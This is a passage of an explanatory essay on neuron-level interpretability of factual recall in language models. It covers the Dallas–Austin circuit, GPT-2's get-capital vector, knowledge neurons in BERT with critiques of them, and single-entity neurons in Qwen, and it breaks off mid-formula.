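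This account leaves out the other 234 neurons, about 91% of the circuit. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* points out that Arora and colleagues explain their circuits through a few hand-picked, easily interpreted neurons, and asks whether less interpretable neurons could have just as much influence. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

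Choosing neurons by their descriptions can also miss neurons with a clear function. Arora and colleagues found an example when they traced the same model on addition problems. The scores of L28/N10436- separate sums ending in 7 from all other sums almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but its description is about how years are formatted in texts about US presidents and historical timelines. Someone looking for arithmetic neurons by description would probably have skipped it. Some of the 234 unnamed neurons in the Dallas circuit could likewise have a specific role in finding Austin.

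### Steering the six groups

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all neurons in a group by −4, −2, −1, 0, 2 or 4 in the original model, not the simplified one. This changed the top answer for five of the six groups, and the new answers fitted the roles the researchers had proposed. For instance, when they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model answered with the capitals of other states. This suggests that these neurons help determine which state the answer concerns, while something else makes the answer a capital.

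Steering the "state" group never changed the top answer, even though all six neurons had passed the threshold. This may be because the model doesn't need the word "state" here, since "Dallas" already points to Texas and "capital" already specifies what to look for, or because some of the unnamed neurons carry the same information. The top answer is also a coarse measure, because steering could have lowered the logit of "Austin" considerably without moving it out of first place.

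The five successes also call for some caution, because Arora and colleagues reported selected effects from among the six multipliers. A group therefore counts as changing the answer even if only an extreme multiplier does it. A multiplier of −4 reverses the sign of every activation and makes it four times as large, which does more than suppress the group. Because the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron can occur on quite different text, reversing them may push the output towards something unrelated to the question. Multiplying by 0 would be a cleaner test of whether the model's answer depends on a group.

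### One neuron for "say a capital"

L23/N8079- has the highest score of the four "say a capital" neurons. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". In these questions the capital comes after "Answer:", not after "is", so the description is too narrow if the neuron acts at "Answer:".

Arora and colleagues steered this neuron on all 50 questions. They multiplied its activation by numbers from 0, which switches it off, to 2, which doubles it, in steps of 0.25. At each step they measured the probabilities of the right capital ("Austin"), the state ("Texas") and the city in the question ("Dallas"). Steering the neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions, presumably when they turned it down. These multipliers are milder than the ones used on the groups, and they never reverse the sign of the neuron's activation.

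This is strong evidence that a single neuron can matter for the answer. It is also evidence against L23/N8079- storing a particular fact, such as the link between Texas and Austin, because questions about many states depend on it. The neuron seems to contribute to the relation "capital of" in general, and other components probably determine which capital the model names.

If the neuron raises the logits of all capitals equally, it could lift "Austin" above "Texas" without widening the gap between "Austin" and "Sacramento". The experiment doesn't test this directly, because Arora and colleagues didn't report the probabilities of other capitals when they steered the neuron. If "Austin" stayed well ahead of "Sacramento" with the neuron switched off, the model would still have information about which capital belongs to Texas.

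Neuronpedia, a platform for examining the internals of language models, demonstrates a similar result on the Dallas question in *The Residual Stream*. The demonstration suppressed learned features for the "capital" step instead of neurons, and the model answered "Texas". In both cases the model still gets from the city to the state, but it no longer goes on to the capital.

Much of L23/N8079-'s effect on the answer may be indirect. Eight more layers follow it, and two of them contain the "say Austin" neurons, so it could help activate neurons like these. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) calls neurons that contribute directly to the prediction "value neurons" and neurons that activate them "query neurons". Here, "value" refers to a whole neuron, not just its output vector. A neuron's overall RelP score includes both direct and indirect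 effects, so it doesn't distinguish the two roles. Arora and colleagues also used a version of RelP that estimates how much one neuron directly affects another by stopping gradients at the MLP blocks between them.

Steering here multiplies the neuron's activation, so an activation close to zero stays close to zero. This experiment therefore can't show whether L23/N8079- would make the model produce a capital in a text unrelated to capitals. An experiment on GPT-2 tested something similar, but with the output of a whole MLP block.

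### A get-capital step in GPT-2

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave a 24-layer GPT-2 one example question about a capital, with its answer, and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they projected the residual stream at the final position onto the vocabulary. "Poland" was the top token from layer 15 to layer 18. The output of the MLP block in layer 19 changed the top token to "Warsaw", and it stayed the same in the remaining layers.

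Merullo and colleagues saved that output, a single vector, and used it in prompts unrelated to capitals. One prompt repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". Normally the model would continue with "China". When the saved vector replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

It may seem strange that one fixed vector can turn Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing. An invented example shows how it could work:

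| | China | Beijing | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from a residual stream containing "China" | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of the get-capital vector | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The get-capital vector promotes "Beijing" and "Warsaw" equally. "Beijing" ranks first because the residual stream already scored it above "Warsaw", as one would expect if the vectors for China and Beijing are similar. If the stream contained "Poland" instead, the same vector would put "Warsaw" first. Researchers had found the same kind of arithmetic a decade earlier in word2vec, a method for representing words as vectors, where the difference between the vectors for a country and its capital is roughly the same for many countries.

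The vector had a moderate effect across 248 countries and territories. The typical rank of the right capital, measured by averaging reciprocal ranks, improved from about 10th to about 3rd, and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. For US states, the rank improved from about 17th to 4th. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries, compared with about 20% of states. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 had only weak associations between some of the less frequently mentioned countries and their capitals. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Such mistakes are to be expected when a vector promotes capitals in general and the residual stream doesn't clearly favour the right one.

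Merullo and colleagues had to intervene more strongly than GPT-2 appeared to do by itself. They replaced the outputs of several MLP blocks at once, and chose the range of layers because it gave good results. They also designed the prompts so the country would already be at the top of the residual stream. They then repeated the procedure in GPT-J, using vectors from that model. Turning words into uppercase worked well there, but the effect on capitals was weaker.

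Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as country to capital. A relation such as country to official language is harder to represent with a fixed vector. If adding the same vector to "Spain" and to "Mexico" produced exactly "Spanish" each time, the vectors for Spain and Mexico would have to be the same.

When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the model no longer went through a stage where "Poland" was the top token, and "Warsaw" was on top from layer 16. Presumably, attention could copy the answer from earlier in the prompt, so the model didn't need to convert the country into its capital. This supports the idea that the MLP update helps the model recall facts from training, rather than occurring whenever the next word is a capital.

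Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave a different account in 2023, in which attention most often selected the answer from the information at the subject's last token. In the GPT-2 example, attention brings only the country to the final position, and an MLP block converts it to the capital. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear how the two mechanisms interact. The models may well use both, since Geva and colleagues also found some MLP blocks whose top token was the answer.

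The saved vector is the output of a whole block, which has 4,096 neurons in this model, so the experiment doesn't show that any single neuron can act as a get-capital function. But it shows that a model can use a general "capital" direction without adding information about a particular country. L23/N8079- might contribute to a similar direction in Llama.

### MLP blocks that promote every candidate

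A model needs both the country and the relation to answer correctly, and information about each can reach the output separately. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how the two combine in Pythia-2.8b, an open model, using short prompts such as "Fact: Germany has capital city". For each prompt, they looked at words associated with the subject and possible answers to the relation. In the Germany example, the first set includes "German", "Rhine" and "BMW", the second includes "London", "Rome" and "Canberra", and both include "Berlin".

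Chughtai and colleagues measured the direct effect of each component on these words at the final position. Attention blocks consist of several heads, each of which moves its own information between positions. The researchers could separate what each head took from the subject and what it took from the relation. Some heads took mainly from the subject and could promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked which country he was from. Others took at least ten times as much from the relation as from the subject, and promoted many possible answers. For capital cities, the two most important of these relation heads promoted many cities by roughly the same amounts whichever country the prompt named.

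The MLP blocks at the final position behaved like the second kind of head. Chughtai and colleagues found that, for a range of relations, the blocks' combined output promoted many possible answers and boosted the correct one less than the others they checked. When they varied the athlete in prompts about sports, the blocks promoted some sports more than others, but the pattern hardly changed.

The model can still answer correctly because the contributions add up. "Berlin" gets support for being associated with Germany and for being a capital, while "Rhine" gets only the first kind of support and "Rome" only the second. The invented neurons for French cities and for capitals combined in the same way, but Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in a trained model, where the contributions came from heads and blocks rather than single neurons.

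This result makes it less likely that a neuron in the MLP blocks at the final position stores a capital, but it doesn't apply to earlier positions. MLP blocks could still add "Berlin" to the vector at "Germany", and attention could later retrieve it from there. Chughtai and colleagues didn't count such indirect effects when they measured the MLP output. The result also doesn't rule out more specific neurons within the blocks. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that individual neurons would promote much narrower sets of words than the blocks as a whole, so the blocks' summed output could hide a few neurons that respond to particular countries.

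The dataset was small and hand-written, and the results cover only prompts for which the correct answer had one of the model's ten highest logits. Preliminary results also suggested that the subject has more influence on the relation heads in larger models, so the two sources of information might be less separate in a larger model than in Pythia.

### Neurons tied to one answer

Most of the neurons with a recognisable function on these questions are tied to a relation, as L23/N8079- is, or to a broad category, such as places in Texas. The clearest candidates for neurons tied to one answer are the three "say Austin" neurons in Llama, but even these look less specific on inspection.

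All three neurons are in the last two layers, by which point the model may already have recalled "Austin". Two are in the last layer, so their output goes straight to the unembedding and can't affect any further recall. They could be amplifiers, like the "review" neuron in OLMo.

One of them, L30/N8371+, has the description "words ending in 'un'", which is puzzling because "Austin" doesn't end in "un". The description may be poor, or it may fit the text on which the neuron fires most strongly but not the Dallas question, where it fires less strongly. If the description is roughly right, the neuron responds to the form of a word and not to anything about Texas. It could then help the model produce "Austin" as a neuron for words beginning with "P" might help it produce "Paris", and it would be just as useful when the answer was a person called Austin.

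A stronger candidate comes from Gemma 2 2B, which has 239,616 MLP neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* compared the Dallas prompt with one about San Francisco, whose answer is Sacramento. It scored each neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by its gradient. This score estimates how far copying the neuron's San Francisco activation into the Dallas prompt would move the output from "Austin" towards "Sacramento". Neuron 270 in layer 19 stood out. Changing only this neuron's activation at the last token of the Dallas prompt, by the difference between the two prompts, raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from near zero to 15.4%.

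An increase of 5.7 is very large for one neuron. If no other logit changed, it would multiply the odds of "Sacramento" by about 300, so the probability would have started at roughly 0.06%. Apparently unlike L23/N8079-, this neuron moves the model from one capital towards another rather than from a capital to a state. But it accounted for only part of the difference between the prompts. Changing the 100 highest-scoring neurons raised the measured logit shift to about 11 and did switch the model's prediction, whereas changing random neurons had almost no effect.

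The post describes about 20 hours of exploratory work on one model with a few families of prompts, so the result needs replication. It also doesn't establish what the neuron responds to, because the two prompts differ in city, state and capital. A neuron that represents Sacramento would produce this result, but so would one that represents California, or one whose activation differs between the West Coast and the South. Asking for each state's largest city would help distinguish these possibilities. If copying the neuron's activation from the California prompt to the other prompt then promoted "Los Angeles", the neuron would be carrying information about California and not the name of its capital.

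## Do "knowledge neurons" store the facts they are named for?

The search that found Gemma's Sacramento neuron compared two prompts. Years earlier, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had searched for the neurons behind thousands of facts, using several phrasings of each. They traced a typical fact to about four neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Their experiments give good evidence that these neurons affect the model's answers, but whether the neurons store the facts, as the name suggests, is still in dispute.

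### Searching for a fact in BERT

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and its attention can use words on both sides of a blank. The version they used has 12 layers and 36,864 neurons, the same as the smallest GPT-2.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" took its facts from PARAREL, a dataset with several phrasings for each relation. Each fact is a triple, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin, and each phrasing turns it into a prompt with the answer left blank ("The capital of Ireland is ___"). Dropping relations with fewer than four phrasings left 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, or about nine prompts per fact.

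The search then went as follows:

1. Give every neuron an attribution score on each prompt for the fact.
2. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass step 2 on a large enough share of the prompts.

Step 3 is meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, since these should change with the phrasing. It can't remove a neuron that is important on every prompt, whatever the fact, because that neuron would also pass for all nine phrasings.

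The search covers only neurons at the position of the blank. It could find a neuron there that amplifies "Dublin", but it would miss a neuron at "Ireland" that makes many facts about Ireland available, however important that neuron was.

### What the attribution score measures

The score is an adaptation of integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to measure how much each input contributes to a network's output. Let ā be the neuron's activation on the prompt, and let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to a. Then

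score = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where P′ is the gradient of P. In words, turn the neuron up gradually from zero to its actual activation, measure the gradient along the way, and multiply the average gradient by the activation. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Averaging helps because a gradient measured only at the end of the path can be misleading, a problem that *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) calls gradient saturation. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 2 adds 4.6 to the logit of "Dublin", which raises its probability from 50% to 99%. At 99% the probability can hardly rise further, so the gradient there is tiny, and multiplying it by the activation would attribute less than 5 percentage points to the neuron. Multiplying the activation by the average gradient over the whole path gives the correct figure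 of 49 points.

But setting the neuron to zero would also lower the probability by 49 points. The two numbers match because integrating a rate of change gives the total change. The formula therefore equals P(ā) − P(0), which is the effect of ablating that one neuron, so the score as defined gives no more information about storage than an ablation would.

As with RelP, the advantage over ablation is speed. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, far too little time to vary 36,864 neurons one at a time. They presumably turned many neurons up together, in which case the scores only approximate the effects of single ablations, because a neuron's neighbours are also turned down while its gradient is measured.

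### Four neurons per fact

The search found 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact on average, most of them in BERT's top layers. For each relation, Dai and colleagues started by requiring neurons to pass on 70% of the prompts, then moved this threshold in steps of five points until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The overall average had to fall in that range, so it isn't evidence that BERT uses about four neurons to represent a fact.

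*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the threshold is fixed at 70%, the average number of neurons the search finds per fact in BERT ranges from about 0.2 to 29, depending on the relation.

The overlap between the sets is more informative than their size. Pairs of facts with different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, so the search wasn't simply finding neurons that matter for every prompt. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by activation instead of attribution, such pairs shared an average of 1.92 of their roughly four neurons.

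Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, or about 30% of a typical set. Some knowledge neurons, like L23/N8079- in Llama, therefore seem to be tied to a relation such as "capital of" rather than to one fact.

### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 60% would fall to about 43% or rise to about 79%. Doing the same to the neurons selected by activation changed the probability by less than 2%.

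Suppressing four of BERT's 36,864 neurons evidently affects the answer. But the attribution score selects neurons for their effect on the probability of that answer, so we should expect suppressing them to lower it more than suppressing other neurons does. On average, about 71% of the original probability remains, so if the four neurons stored the fact, something else in BERT must have stored it too.

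Commenters on an online forum raised several of these points in 2021 while discussing an early version of the paper. One sceptic suspected that attribution was just a slightly noisy way to search for neurons whose removal hurts performance. The sceptic also thought that the success of doubling the neurons' activations slightly undercut the idea that the model retrieves a stored fact. Doubling should help if the neurons merely have large gradients on these prompts, but it is less obvious why a model that looks up a fact would do so much better when the result is scaled up.

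Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on web pages that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact, with the answer blanked out. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mention only the subject and −0.018 on random prompts. The search for the neurons had not used these texts, so they provide an independent test. But in the texts that mention only the subject, the researchers blanked out random words, so the missing word often wasn't a name. A neuron that fires whenever the name of a place or person is missing could account for part of the difference.

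For Ireland and Dublin, the two neurons fired most strongly (6.36) on a text about a trip to "the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" blanked out. They fired weakly or not at all on texts that described Dublin without mentioning that it is the capital. So the neurons respond to the relation, not just to the pair of names. The forum's sceptic found this unsurprising, because the search had selected neurons using prompts that contain the word "capital". A harder test would check whether the neurons stay inactive on texts about the capital of France.

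### Writing a new answer into the neurons

If a knowledge neuron's value contains the answer, it should be possible to replace it. Dai and colleagues tried this on ten facts per relation, using only knowledge neurons that fewer than 10% of the relation's other facts shared. They changed each neuron's value vector v to

v − t + 8t′

where t and t′ are the embeddings (the vectors that represent words) of the old answer and the new one.

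| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model no longer gives the old answer | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Model gives the new answer | 34.4% | 0.0% |

Editing about four neurons changed the top answer in a third of cases, which shows that these neurons fire on the prompts and that what they write reaches the output. It doesn't show that the old answer was stored there. When an edited neuron has activation a, the edit adds an extra a(8t′ − t) to the residual stream, which pushes towards the new answer whatever the neuron did before. Editing any neuron that fires strongly at the blank might therefore have the same effect. Random neurons are a weak comparison because many barely fire on the prompt. A better comparison would be neurons that fire just as strongly but have low attribution scores.

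In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues tested whole relations by taking the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts and setting their values to zero. They measured the effect in perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the right word, so doubling it halves that probability. For place of birth, perplexity roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. For work location, it rose from 58 to 140, and by 10.1% on other relations. So these neurons are fairly specific to their relation, but setting them to zero is far from enough to erase it. BERT was also already poor at predicting birthplaces, with a perplexity of 1,450 before the neurons were changed.

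### The same search finds grammar neurons

Niu and colleagues applied the search to a rule of grammar rather than a fact about the world. The English determiners "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. The researchers used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They took 283 combinations of determiner and noun, put each into 1,000 sentences, and ran the knowledge-neuron search on BERT with the determiner as the missing word.

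The search found one neuron, in layer 9, for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It found another, in layer 10, for most of the singular combinations and for none of the plural ones. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search hadn't involved these words. The neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts, and the results were concentrated in a few neurons to a similar degree.

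Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron depends on which words tend to occur together rather than on the rule of grammar.

Suppressing the grammar neurons made one determiner about 4.2 times as likely and cut another to about 39% of its previous probability. Yet it reversed BERT's preference between the right and wrong determiner in at most 5.2% of cases. These findings are compatible because BERT starts out very confident. If the right word is initially 100 times as likely as the wrong one, it is still about nine times as likely after the wrong word becomes 4.2 times as likely and the right one falls to 39% of its previous probability.

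Edits to facts also had mixed success. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which Yao and colleagues used knowledge neurons to change facts in two larger models. The edits produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Dai and colleagues' 34.4% falls within this range, but edits to GPT-J, the model in the evaluation that continues text as current chatbots do, succeeded in at most 11.34% of cases. Niu and colleagues found that suppressing grammar neurons had weaker effects in Llama 2 than in the smaller models, and they suggest that each neuron matters less as models grow.

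Finding grammar neurons undermines the inference that a successful search reveals stored knowledge about the world. It isn't clear that it also counts against fact neurons, since the method should find neurons with a large effect on any kind of word, and a model could store facts and grammar in the same way. Researchers have since identified neurons for social bias, particular languages and cultures by the same method of scoring neurons, selecting the top ones and intervening on them, according to *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026).

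### Symmetry and synonyms

Niu and colleagues also argued that a model that knows a fact should be able to use it in other forms. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes a philosopher's field to linguistics, the model should call him a linguist. They counted an edit as passing if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

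For these tests they used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of a whole MLP block, and not edits to knowledge neurons. The edits nearly always worked on the original wording, but often failed on the others:

| Model | Original wording | Reversed (two capital relations) | Synonym (field of work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96–100% | 24–25% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 33–34% | 58% |

Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns are associations between words that people can often interpret but that don't match the categories of facts or grammar. Niu and colleagues also argued that the final output depends on the rest of the model, including attention, so researchers should study whole circuits.

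The failures are good evidence that the edits changed something narrower than a belief about Canada, but weaker evidence that the neurons don't store facts. A model could store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so that editing the first wouldn't change the second. The reversed test is also rather harsh, because the model has learned from a lot of text that Rome is the capital of Italy, and the edit didn't contradict that. Someone who accepted that Canada had moved its capital to Rome might still answer "Italy" when asked which country Rome is the capital of.

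Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues, like many philosophers, count something as knowledge only if it holds up when the wording changes. But an association can fail that standard and still be stored somewhere. If one neuron's key and value linked "capital of France" to "Paris", but not "Paris" to "capital of France", the neuron would still store the fact, even if it didn't count as knowledge.

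### The last layer of GPT-2

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues more directly that neurons that store no facts can have high attribution scores. He examined all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP block of the smallest GPT-2 and identified 27 with general functions. Seven of them fire on roughly 80% to 90% of all tokens. Others promote words such as "the", "in" and "and", suppress unsuitable candidates, or respond to the boundaries of clauses and paragraphs. Balogh describes them as routing neurons, which adjust a prediction that is already mostly formed.

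He then ran integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected from random rankings. Eight of the neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, with answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au" (the symbol for gold), so they are unlikely to store any one of these facts.

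Random rankings are a poor baseline, as Balogh acknowledges, because neurons that affect nearly every prediction will also rank high on factual prompts. The recurrence of the same neurons across unrelated facts is better evidence. But nearly 13 of each prompt's 20 neurons are outside this recurring group, and some of these could be specific to a fact.

Balogh also set the 20 top-ranked neurons to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, and it rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. He explains that the neurons promote common function words, so removing them lets the factual signal from attention have more effect on the output.

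The direction of this effect is puzzling because removing a neuron with a positive score should, by definition, lower the probability of the answer. Balogh probably ranked neurons by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, so that his top 20 included many neurons that make the answer less likely. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons with high positive scores that recurred across paraphrases. If Balogh did ignore the sign, he removed a different kind of neuron, and the rise of 8.0 points is weak evidence about knowledge neurons as Dai and colleagues defined them.

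In another experiment, Balogh took five pairs of prompts about countries and capitals and copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one prompt to the other. If these neurons carried the fact, copying their activations from a prompt about France to one about Germany should make "Paris" more likely. None of the five facts transferred, and the probability of the copied answer changed by less than 0.02 points. Five pairs is a very small sample, and he treats the experiment only as an illustration.

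He also tested whether the answer might be spread over the block's roughly 3,040 other neurons. He added up what these neurons wrote on each of 160 factual prompts and checked how the sum ranked the correct answer. The correct answer was in the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly ones where few completions make sense, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". None of the 15 capitals made the top ten, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. So the last block doesn't seem to supply capitals, whether through a few neurons or many.

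*Darkness Visible* is a single-author preprint that covers only the last layer of one small model from 2019. That layer is also the least likely place to find stored facts if recall happens mainly in earlier layers, as Geva and colleagues found in larger GPT-style models. BERT's attention works differently from that of GPT-style models, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

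### Influence without storage

Balogh's general objection is that using integrated gradients to locate facts confuses influence with storage. He compares the neurons to highway signs. Changing a sign can send many drivers to the wrong city, even though the city isn't in the sign.

Three invented neurons make the point more exactly. Each raises the probability of "Paris" from 10% to 27% on a prompt about the capital of France:

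| What makes the neuron fire | What it does | Score | Contains the link between France and Paris? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" and "capital of" together | promotes "Paris" | 0.17 | yes |
| a "Paris" signal supplied by attention | promotes "Paris" | 0.17 | no |
| any question about a place | suppresses "the" and "a" | 0.17 | no |

The attribution score is identical for all three neurons because it measures only how much the probability changes. The paraphrase filter doesn't distinguish them either, since all three could pass it. Comparing facts with different relations would identify the third neuron, because it would also appear for questions about rivers or birthplaces, but the second would still look specific to "Paris".

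Dai and colleagues can answer part of Balogh's objection. Their sets of neurons for different relations had almost no overlap, the opposite of what he found in GPT-2, so most of BERT's knowledge neurons aren't general-purpose neurons that appear for every fact. But they could still be amplifiers, and they are in the top layers, at the blank, where an amplifier would be useful.

Dai and colleagues also claimed less than the term "knowledge neuron" implies. They usually wrote that these neurons "express" a fact, and they presented storage in MLP blocks as a hypothesis. Expressing a fact is close to the second of the four claims about a "Paris neuron", that it helps produce the answer on a given prompt. The suppression results support that claim well, and the consistency across paraphrases extends it from one prompt to several.

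The best defence of the claim that these neurons store facts is that a fact may be stored in several places at once. The four neurons would then hold part of it, and the model would still answer correctly without them because other neurons or attention heads hold the rest. In the 2021 forum discussion, a defender of the paper argued that finding even part of where a fact is stored would be progress, but conceded that Dai and colleagues hadn't necessarily done so. The defender also thought it significant that single neurons had worked at all, since a fact could just as well have depended on directions that cut across many neurons. If storage is partial, we should expect suppression to reverse a prediction only rarely, as Niu and colleagues found. But this defence is incompatible with the idea that a fact is in four neurons, and we can't tell from a drop of 29% whether those neurons held part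 of the fact or only amplified it.

More recent evidence shows that neurons whose output matches the answer can have very large effects. In a case study of Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, *ACE* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to 3.2% after removing 27 neurons whose vocabulary projections included the correct answer, compared with 59.4% after removing 27 other neurons that also had high importance scores. The content of a neuron's value therefore matters and not just its score, which is evidence against treating all high-scoring neurons as general routing. But the first 27 were chosen because they promote the correct answer, and removing 27 amplifiers of "Paris" could have done the same damage. To tell whether such neurons store the fact or only amplify it, researchers would have to check what makes them fire and whether the "Paris" signal was already in the residual stream before they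 did.

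## Can one neuron stand for a city, a country or a person?

Knowledge neurons act at the position of the missing answer, where it is hard to tell a neuron that stores a fact from one that amplifies it. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) studied the position where the model reads the name that a question is about. They searched for "entity cells", neurons that fire strongly and consistently on mentions of one entity, such as Paris or Barack Obama, across varied prompts. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, activating a single neuron was often enough to make the model answer a question about a person or place that the prompt didn't name. This is the strongest recent evidence that single neurons can matter for factual recall, although it concerns how the model accesses facts more than how it stores them.

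### The stability score

Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from the Wikidata database. The entities were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films. The researchers searched for neurons tied to these entities in seven models: three Qwen models, OLMo-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B.

For each entity, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Dai and colleagues had used different wordings of the same fact. These prompts instead vary the attribute while keeping the name the same, which should exclude neurons tied to a single fact.

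Some neurons fire strongly on almost any text, so Yona and colleagues normalised the activations. They subtracted each neuron's mean activation on 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. If z is the normalised activation, then

stability score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation are now taken over the prompts about the entity. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell. Squaring the mean removes its sign, so a gated neuron can also win with strongly negative activations. Three invented neurons show how the score behaves with two prompts:

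| What the neuron responds to | "The origin of Paris" | "The budget of Paris" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 20 | 22 | 441 |
| "origin" earlier in the text | 30 | 2 | 18 |
| nothing in particular | 3.00 | 3.01 | 1,806 |

The score correctly ranks the first neuron above the second. But the third neuron ranks above both, because its two readings are almost equal by chance and the score divides by their tiny spread. Such coincidences are a concern because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity and Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons. They acknowledge that two prompts can make an individual entity's result unstable. But coincidences can't explain most of the Qwen2.5 results. When they repeated the search in the chat version of the model, whose weights had changed in further training, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron.

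The score also doesn't compare entities with each other. A neuron that fired on every city could score well for Paris, because the comparison is with generic prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which ends in an ordinary word and not a name. The full list of top neurons is better evidence for selectivity, because it has 197 different neurons for the 200 entities. If a general city neuron had ranked first for Paris, it would probably have ranked first for Vienna and Tokyo too.

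For 99% of the entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron is in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The two exceptions are "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary English words. For Paris, the top neuron is L1-N231, neuron 231 in layer 1, and it remains the top neuron when the name is written in other languages and scripts. Most variants of "Barack Obama" also share a top neuron, L2-N10941. "Paris" in Latin letters shares few or no tokens with its name in another script, so L1-N231 can't simply be responding to one string of characters.

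### Reversing the neuron for Obama

To test whether these neurons affect recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by numbers from 1 down to −3, which they call negative ablation. They measured recall by the log-probabilities of correct answers, using the same questions with unfamiliar names as a baseline. A score of 1 means normal recall, and a score of 0 presumably means that the name helps no more than an unfamiliar one. When they multiplied the Obama neuron by −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Trump is a good comparison because reversing a general neuron for US presidents should have damaged recall about both men.

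Yona and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the neuron is necessary, but it has the same weakness as Arora and colleagues' multiplier of −4. If the neuron normally adds 5 units of its value, the model now subtracts 15, a change four times as large as deleting the neuron (multiplying by 0) would cause. Deleting it could have a much smaller effect if other neurons also identify Obama.

Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed Yona and colleagues' checks, which required the model to lose substantial recall about the entity without breaking down in general. The neurons for Paris, London and Spain passed, those for Berlin, Italy and China did not, and France is not on the list.

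A neuron can pass and still affect more than one entity. Three pairs of entities have the same top neuron: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. L2-N10473 passed for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, so "entity-specific" here can only mean that the neuron didn't affect the chosen control entities. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured the activations at the last token, so the neurons may respond to "Madrid" or "Troy" in any context instead of to a city or a person. But names that end in the same word can have different top neurons, as Mexico and New Mexico do.

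### Switching on an entity by hand

Yona and colleagues then tested whether activating the neuron could replace the name. They changed a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" to "Who is the spouse of X?" and intervened at the token "X". First they set the activations in the neuron's layer to their averages over many entities. Then they set the entity's own neuron to

m + s(v − m)

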